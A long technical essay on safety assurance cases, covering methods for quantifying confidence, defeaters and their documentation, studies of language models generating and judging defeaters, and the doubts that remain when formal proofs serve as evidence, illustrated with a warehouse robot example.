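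Dempster's rule combines two independent sources. If their shares for true, false and either are t₁, f₁, u₁ and t₂, f₂, u₂, the combined belief is:

t = (t₁t₂ + t₁u₂ + u₁t₂) / (1 − t₁f₂ − f₁t₂)

The numerator adds the cases in which both sources support the claim, or one supports it and the other is uncommitted. The denominator excludes the cases in which they contradict each other. Graydon and Holloway examine an example by Ayoub and colleagues that combines a fault analysis (0.7 belief, 0.1 disbelief, 0.2 uncommitted) with tests (0.5 belief, 0.2 disbelief, 0.3 uncommitted). Combined belief rises to 0.815, and only 0.074 remains uncommitted. That increase in belief would be unjustified if the analysis and the tests relied on the same faulty data. Ayoub and colleagues acknowledge that evidence in safety arguments often isn't independent.

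Subjective logic uses a similar division into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which again add up to 1. A fourth number, the base rate, is the probability to assume in the absence of evidence. After r observations in favour of a claim and s against it, the opinion is:

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

With no observations, uncertainty is 1. After 500 observations for a claim and 500 against it, belief and disbelief are both about 0.499 and uncertainty is 0.002. The standard method for combining independent opinions adds up their observations, so it also understates uncertainty when sources overlap. Counting the same ten successful brake tests twice would reduce uncertainty from 0.17 to 0.09, even though there is no new evidence.

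Even when a method represents ignorance, strong or plentiful evidence can hide a warning. In one of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, a proof justifies 95% belief that the software for an airport X-ray scanner works as intended, and a failed test justifies 95% disbelief. Subjective logic combines these into 49% belief and 49% disbelief. Adding a weak code inspection, with 60% belief and 40% uncertainty, raises belief to 51%. Engineers should still find out why the test failed, since it may have revealed a fault that neither the proof nor the inspection could detect, such as a wrong compiler setting.

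Bloomfield and Rushby think Dempster-Shafer theory and subjective logic are plausible for judging evidence but unsuitable for the rest of an argument. In their view, such methods are meant to assess soundness, counter-evidence and strength at once, whereas Assurance 2.0 deals with each separately.

### Updating confidence from operating data

Assessors normally estimate confidence before a system enters service, but the assumptions behind the estimate can fail later. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) propose updating the estimate while the system runs. Their example is a machine-learning component that detects traffic cones so that a car can recognise roadworks. In tests before deployment, it detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 in the claim about its performance and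 an uncertainty of 0.0008. Herd and colleagues then add uncertainty by hand because nobody knows how good the test data were.

The claim has a safety performance indicator, which is a measurement with a threshold. Crossing the threshold counts against the claim. For each video frame, a monitor calculates the share of nearby cones that the component missed, and a share of 50% or more is a violation. The monitor groups frames into windows of ten and turns each window into an opinion. A window with no violations gives a belief of 0.83 and no disbelief, while a window with four violations gives a belief of 0.5 and a disbelief of 0.33.

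If C is the current opinion about the claim and I is the opinion from the latest window, the new opinion is:

C′ = ¬I ⊠ (C ⊕ I)

The symbol ⊕ adds the window's evidence to the existing evidence. The symbol ¬ swaps belief and disbelief, so ¬I is the opinion that the indicator has been violated. The operator ⊠ then moves belief in the claim to disbelief in proportion to the belief in a violation, and leaves uncertainty unchanged. Confidence therefore rises a little after a window without violations and drops at once after a window with them.

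Herd and colleagues deliberately depart from ordinary Bayesian updating here because it would let a long record of good tests outweigh an urgent warning. Adding six successes and four failures to the original test counts would lower the success rate only from 95.7% to 95.5%. Their result is more like an alarm level and is no longer a probability in the usual sense, so an operator who put it into the risk formula above would get a number with no clear meaning.

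They tried the method in a driving simulator. In one scene, the component missed several cones, probably because some stood in front of others. Belief in the performance claim dropped with the indicator and then recovered slowly. By the end, the opinion was more certain than at the start but less favourable. In a run without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. A short night-time run left considerable uncertainty because it produced little data. The rule behaved as intended, but they did not compare it with other rules or check whether lower confidence predicted later failures.

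Because of the threshold, the monitor would record no violations if the component missed 40% of the cones in every frame, and confidence in a claim based on detecting 96% of cones would keep rising as more data came in. The method also assumes that windows are independent, although successive windows from one drive share the same weather, road and lighting, so uncertainty probably falls too fast. Herd and colleagues leave that correlation to future work. Their monitor also gets the position of every cone from the simulator, and would need another source on a real road.

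The warehouse robot would be easier to monitor because it could measure its braking at every stop. With the threshold at 3 m/s², a stop at 2.9 m/s² would cause a false alarm. The developers could avoid this by setting the threshold at 2.86 m/s², but they would first have to reprove the theorem with the lower limit. They would also need to measure speed with something other than the sensor whose calibration is in doubt.

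## Do defeaters find real faults in practice?

The best evidence that searching for defeaters finds real faults comes from BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products. The company wrote six safety cases for it between 2010 and 2016. Each had two versions, a GSN argument for auditors and a Bayesian network for the company's engineers, and all six satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, the engineers used eliminative argumentation instead and found more than 20 problems that the earlier cases had missed, as Hobbs (2019) reports in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*.

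The engineers fixed the trivial problems at once. Others required changes to QNX's processes, so the company sent 13 concession requests to its certification body, TÜV Rheinland. In each request, QNX admitted that it was not fully following part of the car safety standard ISO 26262 and included a plan to correct this.

Hobbs describes three of the problems. The first concerned a rule that programmers must publish the results of an automated code check with every change they submit for review. In earlier years, the programmers said they followed the rule, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews supported this. In 2018, they were asked instead whether they could think of any time they hadn't followed it. Some then admitted that they didn't always publish new results after a reviewer had sent a change back. This had worried them for some time, but they had thought it too minor to report.

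The second problem was that a document telling customers about safety-related bugs sometimes went out late. The third concerned tests in which engineers deliberately introduce errors into the core of the operating system. These tests are good evidence only if the artificial errors resemble the random ones in the field, and QNX could not rule out that they differ. The search exposed this assumption, and QNX has since tried to make the tests more realistic.

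The count comes from the company itself, and Hobbs, a QNX engineer, does not list all the problems or rate their severity. Nobody prepared a 2018 case in the old way for comparison. Some of the problems may have arisen after 2016, and any fresh look at the product might have found others. Hobbs also says that ordinary audits could have found the three examples, although they had not. The code-check example suggests that much of the benefit came from the wording of the question, and a team can ask "When did this not happen?" without drawing a diagram.

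Engineers have also applied the method to a much larger system, the one that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beam. In *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues count 509 nodes in its assurance case, including 105 potential defeaters. One claim is that when the beam loses its permit to run, a signal takes under 100 microseconds to reach the equipment that dumps the beam. The potential defeaters include damage to the signal loop and a power failure in the controller. The CERN case shows that the method can be used on a large system, but the 105 defeaters are doubts the engineers recorded, and the count doesn't show how many faults they found in the collider.

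### What kinds of doubt do people record?

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, searched papers from 2004 to 2024 for publicly available safety arguments that included defeaters. Many published cases had none, which left six arguments from ten papers, including the researchers' own work on small drones. Two of the researchers independently labelled each distinct defeater, then agreed on common themes and merged overlapping labels. This produced seven categories, shown here with shortened versions of their drone examples and possible equivalents for the warehouse robot.

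| Category | Drone example | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | The battery has never had a fault, so it is healthy | Nobody has reported weak brakes, so the brakes are good |
| Contextual | The wind is stronger than expected | The floor is wet |
| Evidence validity | Wind tests did not include turbulence | Brake tests used only new brakes |
| Requirements | Diagnostics do not have to check the communications system | No rule limits how far a load may stick out |
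| Structural | The transmitter has no backup | One sensor measures both distance and speed |
| Adversarial | Somebody jams the radio link | Somebody covers the sensor |
| Uncertainty | An unforeseen phenomenon hides an obstacle | A cause of collisions that nobody has imagined |

Contextual defeaters concern assumptions most directly, since Gohar and colleagues define them as cases where a system's standards or assumptions don't hold in its operating environment. Requirements defeaters challenge the assumption that the safety requirements are complete, correct and up to date. Uncertainty defeaters include gaps in knowledge and unanticipated possibilities. Working through the seven categories might make a reviewer more likely to ask about overhanging pallets, but the researchers tried the taxonomy only on their own drone case and left user studies for later.

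"Real-world" in the paper's title means that the doubts come from published safety arguments, not that they turned out to be true. The paper also gives no frequencies, so a developer can't learn from it which kinds of doubt most often reveal a fault.

### Defeater Cards

A one-line defeater such as "Unless the floor is wet" omits who raised it, why it mattered and when to check it again. In June 2026, the same research group proposed a standard form for this information in *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026). They drew 16 documentation criteria from 46 papers and arranged the form around six questions.

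| Part of the card | Fields |
|---|---|
| Metadata | identifier, tag, type, version, date, status |
| What? | affected claim or evidence, description, source |
| Why? | rationale, underlying assumptions, severity or potential impact |
| Who? | people and their expertise, automated tools |
| When? | trigger, frequency, phase of the system's life |
| Where? | component, operating context |
| How? | monitoring and mitigation, reliability and validity, limitations, residual risks |

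Gohar and colleagues say that the "underlying assumptions" field is for the premises someone used to judge whether the doubt is plausible, not for assumptions about the system. In their own example, a drone combines data from several sensors, and the doubt is that disagreement between them makes the drone switch between avoiding an aircraft and ignoring it. But the assumption on the card is that sensor noise behaves the same way in every environment, which seems to be an assumption of the safety argument instead.

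The difference matters when an assumption turns out to be false. The doubt becomes weaker if it depended on that assumption, but stronger if the safety argument did. A maintenance engineer reading the card could not tell which had happened. Recording the two kinds of assumption in separate fields would solve this.

The example also shows how a card can lose its connection to the argument. In the paper's text, the defeater challenges claim G1.2, but on the card the affected claim is labelled C3.2 and worded slightly differently. GSN claim points have the same weakness.

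To evaluate the cards, the researchers filled in one for the drone and one for a molecular program, a set of DNA strands that carries out logical operations. They published 12 more cards from seven systems. They report that the cards revealed unstated assumptions about reaction speeds in the original molecular argument. Nobody outside the group tested the cards, and the researchers did not compare the results with those of reviewers who worked without them.

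### What do practitioners say?

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who work on assurance cases, 12 of whom had used defeaters. Defeaters, peer review and checklists were among the most common ways of judging confidence, and the participants preferred such methods to numerical ones. They also described barriers to assessing confidence, including the extra work, a lack of guidance and the subjectivity of the results.

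One account from the interviews, of 25 problems found with defeaters, may describe a case that is already published, so it can't count as separate confirmation of the QNX result. Diemert also worked on the CERN case and on the largest study of computer-generated defeaters described below. Much of the evidence therefore comes from a small group of people who already use the method.

### Can language models find defeaters?

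Writing defeaters by hand is slow, so several groups have asked large language models to do it. A model that recovers doubts experts have already recorded shows that it can match experts, but it would improve a finished case only by finding valid new ones.

The early tests used GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance* (2023), Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues gave it 22 questions about eliminative argumentation. Its answers averaged 1.40 on a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). The results showed that it could answer questions about the notation accurately, but they did not test whether it could find faults in a real case.

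The group's next study used nine fragments of published cases, eight from CERN and one from the Nav Canada air traffic case. The researchers removed the defeaters, asked the model to supply some, and compared its answers with the originals. Two assessors also rated how reasonable the model's defeaters were. The prompts varied in whether they included a worked example about a light bulb and whether they included background information about the system.

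| Prompt | Similarity in meaning to the originals (1 = identical) | Average rating (1 = totally reasonable, 5 = unreasonable) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.63 | 4.72 |
| example only | 0.64 | 2.94 |
| background only | 0.57 | 4.00 |
| both | 0.60 | 3.89 |

Adding the example raised the rating from nearly the worst possible to "moderately reasonable", but the similarity score hardly changed. Similarity to known defeaters is therefore a poor measure of whether the defeaters a model generates are worth reading. The averages don't show how many of the original defeaters the model reproduced or how many of its own were false alarms. Shahandashti and colleagues add that some of the fragments may have been in the model's training data, since both source cases appeared in 2023.

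*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of these studies. It produced 171 defeaters for the CERN case and for a car's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Two safety experts scored three parts of each defeater from 0 to 2: what is wrong, where in the argument the problem lies and why it matters. One CERN defeater was that the case relies completely on a single system to detect beam loss. It scored 2 for "what" and "where", but only 1 for "why", because its reason was too general.

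Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between the two experts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | 0.383 | 0.167 |
| Where | 0.442 | 0.329 |
| Why it matters | −0.024 | 0.147 |

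For the cruise control, one expert gave the top score for "why", meaning a specific and reasonable rationale, to 55 of 75 defeaters, and the other gave it to 50. They gave the same score to 42 defeaters (56%), while chance alone would have produced about 57%. Both therefore thought most of the defeaters had a good rationale, but they did not agree about which ones. By their scores, between a quarter and a third lacked one. That share is the closest these figures come to a false-alarm rate, but it is only rough, because how well a doubt is explained doesn't establish whether it is correct.

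Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to score defeaters automatically, using those on which the experts had agreed. Its average F1 score, which reflects both missed and mistaken labels and has a maximum of 1, was 0.84. The program can make scoring more consistent, but it is trained to reproduce the experts' judgments and has no other way to check whether a doubt is true. It measures relevance partly by how closely a defeater's wording resembles the text of the case. The doubt about overhanging pallets might score low on that measure because the robot's case never mentions loads.

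Newer models have reviewed whole arguments. In *LLMs as Judges* (2025), Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules and gave them, with GSN cases from healthcare, cars and computing, to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found some real weaknesses, but they sometimes reported problems that didn't exist or made comments too general for a developer to use. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have to refine the reviews.

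All of these models are well behind the best ones, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do. The tests would also be inadequate for a current model. A better test would use an unpublished case with known faults planted in it, count how many the model found, and have engineers investigate everything else it reported. That would give separate counts of planted faults found, new faults found and false alarms.

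False alarms can create a lot of work. In Assurance 2.0, a team that attached all 171 generated defeaters to its cases would have to resolve each one before the top claims could count as true again.

### Do defeaters reduce confirmation bias?

Hobbs says that asking engineers to argue that a system is unsafe uses confirmation bias "positively". The aim is to counter the belief that the system is "safe anyway". *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters* (Shahandashti, 2024) quotes that phrase from the Nimrod review.

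The QNX programmers already knew that they sometimes skipped the code check, and the new question gave them a reason to mention it. So the method probably helps people voice doubts they already have, but there is much less evidence that it helps them think of new ones. The developers also decide for themselves when they have answered a doubt, and a team that believes its robot is safe may accept a weak answer. None of these studies compared two groups reviewing the same case, one with defeaters and one without.

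### Can anyone show that a list is complete?

Goodenough and colleagues accept that no list of defeaters is ever complete, and Viger and colleagues concede a similar point in *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* (2023). The practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed had no agreed rule for when to stop looking for defeaters.

A list of doubts can be complete only when the possibilities are fixed in advance. For example, the stopping theorem has five premises, so five doubts cover every way it could fail to apply, provided its statement includes every condition it needs. The step from the theorem to a real warehouse could fail in ways that no fixed list covers.

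Two teams working separately could at least estimate how many doubts they had both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 doubts, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second team has found half of the first team's doubts. If it has also found half of all doubts, there are about 30 in total. The two lists cover 25 of them, so about 5 are missing. Software engineers have used this calculation to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. It assumes that the teams search independently and that all doubts are equally easy to find. If neither team would ever think of pallets, the estimate will be too low. Teams can therefore use it to detect that a list is incomplete, but not to show that it is complete.

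### Can weak defeaters inflate confidence?

Another concern from the interviews was that developers can reword a claim as a defeater and then eliminate it, which makes the argument look more thorough without testing anything new. The CERN case may contain an example. One defeater for the claim that the signal arrives in less than 100 microseconds is that transmission is too slow, "i.e. not less than 100 microseconds". By itself this only denies the claim, though it could be a useful heading for specific causes of delay. Gohar and colleagues found several published defeaters that amounted to "Unless it doesn't work".

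Such padding is another way to raise a count of eliminated doubts. Adding ten trivial doubts and eliminating them all would change the keypad's score from 4|6 to 14|16. Padding can't make a claim true under the Assurance 2.0 rules, because a refuted defeater has no effect on the claim. But a long list of refuted doubts may still impress a reader who doesn't check what they are.

Gohar and colleagues call the deliberate version "defeater hacking", in which developers leave out, misclassify or select defeaters to make a case look robust. They accept that a card can't prevent this, since a developer can fill in every field for a trivial doubt. They suggest, among other remedies, drawing defeaters automatically from logs and records of past failures, and having third parties assess the case. Both would give the developer, who has the most to gain from easy doubts, less control over which doubts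 are included.

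## What doubts remain after a property has been formally proved?

Proving the stopping theorem shows the developers that its conclusion follows from P1 to P5, provided the prover made no mistake, but they still don't know whether the theorem describes the robot in the warehouse. Goodenough and Weinstock designed their 2015 schema for developers who cite a proof as evidence in an assurance case. The schema uses eliminative argumentation, so it records each remaining doubt as a defeater.

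### From the model to the real system

The top claim is that system S has property P. It is false if S has a counterexample, such as a situation in which the robot hits a shelf. The evidence that no counterexample exists is a proof of Q in M, where M is a mathematical model of S and Q restates P in terms of M. For the robot, M could describe a point that moves along a line and brakes at a minimum rate, and Q could state that the point stops before the obstacle.

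Three doubts remain:

- the proof has a bug
- the model is not credible
- Q does not express P

A bug would undermine the evidence itself. The other two doubts undercut the inference that if Q holds in the model, the real system has no counterexample. A theorem prover can't check this inference, because it works only with descriptions of the robot. Goodenough and Weinstock call it the "inference to reality" and justify it with a further rule, that it is sound if the model is credible and Q correctly states P. The two doubts therefore cover every way the inference can fail, but only because "not credible" is so broad.

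A model can lose credibility in three ways. Its structure or assumed environment may be inconsistent with the system, its parameters may be, or the developers may be unable to prove trivial properties of the model. The last is a symptom of some other fault. For example, the developers might be unable to prove that a robot in the model ever moves. A robot that never moves never hits a shelf, so a theorem that it always stops before hitting one could be true and still be worthless. Contradictory premises would be worse, because every statement follows from them.

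*Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) recommends challenging a formal specification by trying to prove claims that should follow from it and checking that claims that should fail do fail. The robot's developers could prove that it can drive the length of an aisle, then lower the braking bound to 2 m/s² and check that they get a counterexample.

Goodenough and Weinstock word the doubt about Q as "Unless P and Q are not equivalent", but a safety case does not need the two to be equivalent. If Q is the claim that the robot always stops at least 1 cm short of the obstacle, it is stronger than P, and its proof still supports P. The danger is that Q is weaker than P or about something else.

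### A right triangle with imperfect measurements

Under the schema, developers also specify what "has" means in "S has P" by stating how far P may vary and how confident they must be. Goodenough and Weinstock illustrate the need for this with a physical triangle whose sides A and B are 3 and 4. The claim is that the third side, C, is 5, meaning within 0.02 of 5 with 99% confidence. The model is a right triangle in a plane with sides of exactly 3 and 4, and Pythagoras's theorem gives C = √(3² + 4²) = 5.

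The proof is beyond doubt, but the physical triangle may not be flat, and its sides and angle may differ from those in the model. Suppose measurements put sides A and B within 0.02 of their stated lengths and the angle θ between them within 1 degree of 90, each with 99% confidence. We can then calculate the effect of these errors on the third side, C, using the law of cosines, C = √(A² + B² − 2AB cos θ). According to Goodenough and Weinstock, C is within 0.05 of 5 with 99% confidence, but within 0.02 with only 66% confidence. The developers therefore can't make their claim, even though the theorem is true.

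A linear estimate, which is an addition to the original example, shows which premise is mainly responsible.

| Premise | Error | Change in C per unit of error | Contribution to the error in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 3 | 0.02 | A/C = 0.6 | 0.012 |
| B = 4 | 0.02 | B/C = 0.8 | 0.016 |
| θ = 90° | 1°, or 0.0175 radians | AB/C = 2.4 | 0.042 |

If the errors are independent, the total is the square root of the sum of the squared contributions, or about 0.046, close to the published 0.05. The estimate matches less well for the narrower range. With normally distributed errors, it gives 73% confidence that C is within 0.02 of 5, compared with the published 66%. The right-angle premise matters most. The two sides alone would give a total of 0.020, so the developers could barely support their claim even if the angle were perfect. If they halved the error in the sides, they would still need to measure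 the angle to within about 0.4 degrees. Alternatively, they could weaken the claim to "within 0.05".

No physical angle is exactly 90 degrees, so Pythagoras's theorem never strictly applies to a real triangle, and the developers need the law of cosines to calculate how much the difference matters. The robot's theorem is easier to use because its premises are bounds. For example, brakes that deliver 3.4 m/s² fully satisfy the premise "at least 3 m/s²". The developers need only enough confidence that each bound holds, and don't have to calculate how small errors spread through the proof.

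### An engine that only authenticated users can start

Goodenough and Weinstock's more realistic claim is that an unauthenticated user can't start an engine. They allow for some failures, claiming 99% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below 0.001. The model is a state machine, which consists of the system's possible states and the transitions between them. The proof shows that an unauthenticated user can't reach the "start engine" state in this model.

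Here there is no equivalent of the law of cosines. One missing transition might make no difference, or it might let anybody start the engine. The case for the model's credibility therefore rests on four claims:

- the current model is a revision of earlier ones in which nobody could prove the property
- a tool derived the model from the actual code
- every state can be reached
- the internal consistency checks all pass

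The claim about reachable states addresses a serious problem, since the theorem would be trivially true if nobody could reach "start engine" in the model. Deriving the model from the code is also good evidence that the two match, as long as the tool that derives it works.

The history of failed proofs is more ambiguous. It shows the property was not trivially true in the earlier models, but developers who keep revising a model until the proof succeeds may have removed a real fault from the model and left it in the engine. A reviewer would want to know whether each revision corrected the model or reflected a change to the protocol. None of the four claims concerns how people use the engine, although one listed doubt is that the model's transition conditions and frequencies do not match actual operation.

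### Which doubt is the most serious?

From his own experience, Rushby ranks errors in formalization as the first doubt. The proof can be sound and complete but "may not mean what we think it means". Second is incomplete analysis, such as a gap between the verified design and the code that runs. An unsound prover is a distant third. All the major verification systems had had flaws, but he knew of no false result that was later used in a larger project. A formalization error also does no harm unless the proof relies on it, which is why the flaws other people found in some of Rushby's own specifications didn't invalidate his theorems.

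Recent work on AI-written proofs supports the choice of first place in this ranking. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The specifications came from fuzz harnesses, which are small programs developers use to try to crash a library with random data. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that a user of these proofs must still trust: that the harness and theorem capture the intended property, that the model of the processor and operating system is accurate, and that the proof checker is sound. These correspond closely to the schema's three doubts.

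Their criticism concerns the harness. In their example library, a client opens a stream of data, reads it in pieces and closes it. The harness reads only once, and a proof shows that it never crashes on inputs up to 64 MB. But the library limits each read to the total size of the stream instead of the amount left, so a client that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream reads 16 bytes past the end. The theorem is true of the harness, but if developers take it as a theorem about the library, their Q is much weaker than their P.

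Formalization errors are common in hardware too. In the hardware study in *FCP* (2026), only 44 of 98 formalized properties were equivalent to the reference versions. Most of the others were stronger, weaker or not comparable, and the baseline method gave 56 false assurances. The researchers also planted faults, including 50 properties whose conclusion was replaced with "true". Such a property holds for every design, and a self-check would have let 30 of the 50 be used to certify a buggy design. Checks for empty or trivially true properties, combined with a comparison against a peer's version, caught all of these.

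Human review of specifications helps but can miss errors. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) manually reviewed the specifications in a benchmark of 43 software projects. They then let AI agents submit formal proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong. These proofs revealed several errors that the reviewers had missed.

Faulty proofs are a smaller worry, but they still occur. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that build verified checkers for the output of untrusted solvers. Reviewers found a spurious proof that arose between two trusted components that read the same text. The AI-written library proofs are typically 600,000 lines long and nobody reads them, so confidence in them depends entirely on the checker and the programs around it.

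Rushby also proposes a way to turn these doubts into a probability. He calls software perfect if it will never fail, however long it runs. The chance that it fails on a given demand can't exceed the chance that it is imperfect. For a simple verified monitor, he suggests a probability of imperfection of about 10⁻⁴. Most of that covers formalization errors and incomplete analysis, and only 10⁻⁵ covers an unsound prover. If the monitor guards a more complex system that fails once in 10,000 demands, the two probabilities can be multiplied to give 10⁻⁸. The robot's governor guards its planner in the same way.

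The multiplication is mathematically justified, but the 10⁻⁴ is Rushby's judgement of what careful checking could achieve. His budget also leaves out wrong requirements. He considers them the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, but treats them as a flaw in the wider safety case.

### Proof hazards in an infusion pump

An earlier pattern from the same institute as the schema divides the doubts differently. Chaki, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Assurance Cases for Proofs as Evidence*, argue that a proof is free from "proof hazards", meaning the various ways in which it could mislead. They require four subclaims:

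- all the relevant assumptions are valid
- the model is accurate enough for the conclusion to hold in the real world
- the chain of logic in the proof is sound
- the implementation is consistent with the model

One example is a hypothetical infusion pump with software from outside suppliers. A drug library in the pump gives soft and hard limits on the infusion rate for each drug and clinical setting. The pump must accept a rate within the soft limits, give a warning and require an override for a rate between the soft and hard limits, and refuse anything beyond the hard limits. The supplier writes these policies as an assertion in the program and delivers a proof that the program never violates it. The manufacturer checks the proof with its own small checker, so it doesn't have to trust the supplier or the tools that found the proof.

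For each assumption, the pattern offers four kinds of support: experience with similar systems, analysis, a check that the software makes while it runs, and tests that have not contradicted the assumption. Developers also have to show that they have identified all the assumptions, which is probably the hardest part, but Chaki and colleagues leave it undeveloped "for brevity". For example, if a nurse selects the adult setting for an infant, the pump may accept a dangerous rate without violating its assertion. *Assurance Cases for Formally Demonstrated Conformance Relations* (Gurfinkel, Chaki and colleagues, 2010) presents a more general version of the pattern, in which developers at least have to argue about significant aspects of the system that the model omits.

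The pattern improves on the 2015 schema by making the match between code and model a separate claim. The schema better addresses whether the proved property is the right one. The pump's assurance case states only as context that the policies can be reduced to program assertions, and a reviewer could easily miss it.

### Does a proof certify software?

Zhong Shao, a computer scientist in a Yale group that worked on verifying a small operating system kernel, argues for treating software separately from its surroundings. *Certified Software* (Shao, 2010) defines certified software as an executable program with a machine-checkable proof that it has no bugs with respect to a stated claim. The definition excludes hardware, operators and the physical world, because nobody can predict the physical world or formally certify how people behave. Shao accepts that the specification may fail to describe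 that world. But if the system malfunctions, engineers at least know that the software met its specification, and can look for the fault elsewhere.

Researchers at McMaster University called this definition "seriously flawed". Bender, Maibaum and colleagues (2011), in *Positioning Verification in the Context of Software/System Certification*, point out that software can satisfy its specification and still be unsafe, mainly because the specification may be wrong. They say an evaluator must examine the specification as well as the code. A proof is evidence about how the code relates to the specification, but it can't show that the specification suits the system, or that the evidence as a whole is enough to put the system into use.

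Bender and colleagues give the example of the Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario. Engineers verified all the code of its shutdown system, tens of thousands of lines, against formal requirements. They kept the shutdown system physically and logically separate from a control system of about half a million lines, which they certified to a much lower level. The verification was important to the regulators, but Bender and colleagues say the safety case needed a lot more.

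The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Shao writes that certified software alone can't guarantee that a computer system is dependable, and Bender and colleagues call verification a powerful tool. They disagree mainly about what the word "certified" should cover. The McMaster usage seems safer, because a buyer who sees the word will probably assume that somebody has assessed the whole product. Shao's separation is still useful for tracing which assumptions a case depends on. If the warehouse operator changes the floor, the stopping proof remains valid and only the premises need checking again.

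Evidence from verified programs supports both positions. Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found 16 bugs in three such systems, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. All 16 came from violated assumptions and were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools or the layer that connects verified code to the rest of the system. In more than eight months of searching, they found no bugs in the verified protocols, which were as dependable as Shao had hoped. The blog post *who watches the watchers* describes a more recent example, lean-zip, a file compression program with verified compression and decompression. A 156-byte file that claims to hold several exabytes of data crashes it, because the proofs don't cover the part that reads archive headers.

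### Placing the robot's premises

The robot's developers can now sort their doubts by where each one falls in the schema.

| Condition | In the theorem? | Doubt if the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| P1 to P4: braking, delay, range error and speed | yes | a model parameter is inconsistent with the robot |
| P5: aisle width | yes, but the proof never uses it | the same, with no effect on stopping |
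| No load sticks out ahead of the sensor | no | the model's structure is inconsistent with the robot |
| No obstacle moves | only in the word "stationary" | the assumed environment is inconsistent with the warehouse, or Q does not express P |
| The robot runs the verified version of the governor | no | the model's structure is inconsistent with the robot |
| The prover accepts only valid steps | no | the proof has a bug |

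P1 to P4 are the easiest to deal with, because each gives the developers a quantity to measure and a limit to compare it with. They also cover some less obvious problems. A sloping floor that weakens the braking violates P1, and a glass door that the sensor fails to detect violates P3, because the measured gap is wrong by more than 0.2 m.

A moving forklift could fall under either of two doubts, depending on the top claim. If the claim is that the robot doesn't hit anything, Q is too weak to express it. If the claim covers only stationary obstacles, Q expresses it well, but the warehouse also contains moving ones. In either case, the robot can hit the forklift even though every premise of the theorem is true. Suppose P1 to P4 are at their limits, the true gap is 0.9 m, and the forklift is approaching at 1 m/s when the governor starts to brake. The robot is still moving at about 1.3 m/s when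 the two collide.

The developers could extend the theorem to cover the forklift. With an obstacle speed of 1 m/s, the formula from Mitsch and colleagues requires the governor to brake at a measured gap of about 1.83 m instead of 1.1 m. The new theorem adds the premise that no obstacle moves faster than 1 m/s, which somebody has to enforce or monitor. Some doubt about forklifts therefore remains, but the condition that was missing is now a number that the operator can check against the warehouse speed limit.

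## Can software carry a proof's premises into an assurance case?

If the warehouse developers extend the stopping theorem to cover forklifts, somebody has to copy its new premise, the limit on obstacle speed, into the assurance case. Until then, the case cites a theorem whose conditions it doesn't list. A theorem prover stores the theorem, its hypotheses and the steps of its proof as data, so software could do the copying. Some researchers have generated part of a case from a proof or from a model of the design. Others write the case by hand and link it to the theorems it cites.

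### From a proof tree to a GSN diagram

Basir, Denney and Fischer (2009), in *Deriving Safety Cases for the Formal Safety Certification of Automatically Generated Code*, began with the reasoning that leads up to a proof. Their example is a program produced by a code generator, and the property is that it never reads a variable before giving it a value. The GSN argument narrows this claim step by step:

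1. The program is safe if every read of every variable is safe.
2. The variable xhatmin is safe if each read of it is safe, including those at locations 161, 205 and 294.
3. A read is safe if every path to it gives the variable a value, nothing later on the path undoes this, and the two facts together imply the safety condition.
4. Each of these subclaims leads to one or more verification conditions, which are formulas that an automated theorem prover has to prove.

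Each step works through a list, and assumption nodes in the diagram state that the lists of variables, reads, paths and verification conditions are complete. If the analysis missed a path, the program could read an empty variable even if the prover proved every formula it received. A reviewer who had only the proofs would have no reason to ask about missing paths.

The proofs were still single nodes at the bottom of the diagram. In *Deriving Safety Cases from Automatically Constructed Proofs*, Basir, Denney and Fischer converted the proofs into GSN as well. They used natural deduction proofs, in which each step adds or removes one logical connective, such as "and" or "if … then". Such a proof is a tree with the theorem at its root, so it maps easily onto GSN.

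| In the proof | In the GSN diagram |
|---|---|
| the theorem | the top goal |
| the inference rule used at a step | a strategy |
| the statements the rule needs | subgoals |
| a hypothesis assumed during the proof | a justification beside the strategy |

The most useful template is the one for proving "if A, then B", where the prover assumes A temporarily and derives B. Basir, Fischer and Denney, in *Deriving Safety Cases from Machine-Generated Proofs*, print a version that separates the hypotheses the proof uses from those it doesn't. For the stopping theorem, it would work like this:

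1. The top goal is "If P1 to P5 hold, the robot stops before the obstacle".
2. The strategy below it is to assume the premises temporarily and show the conclusion.
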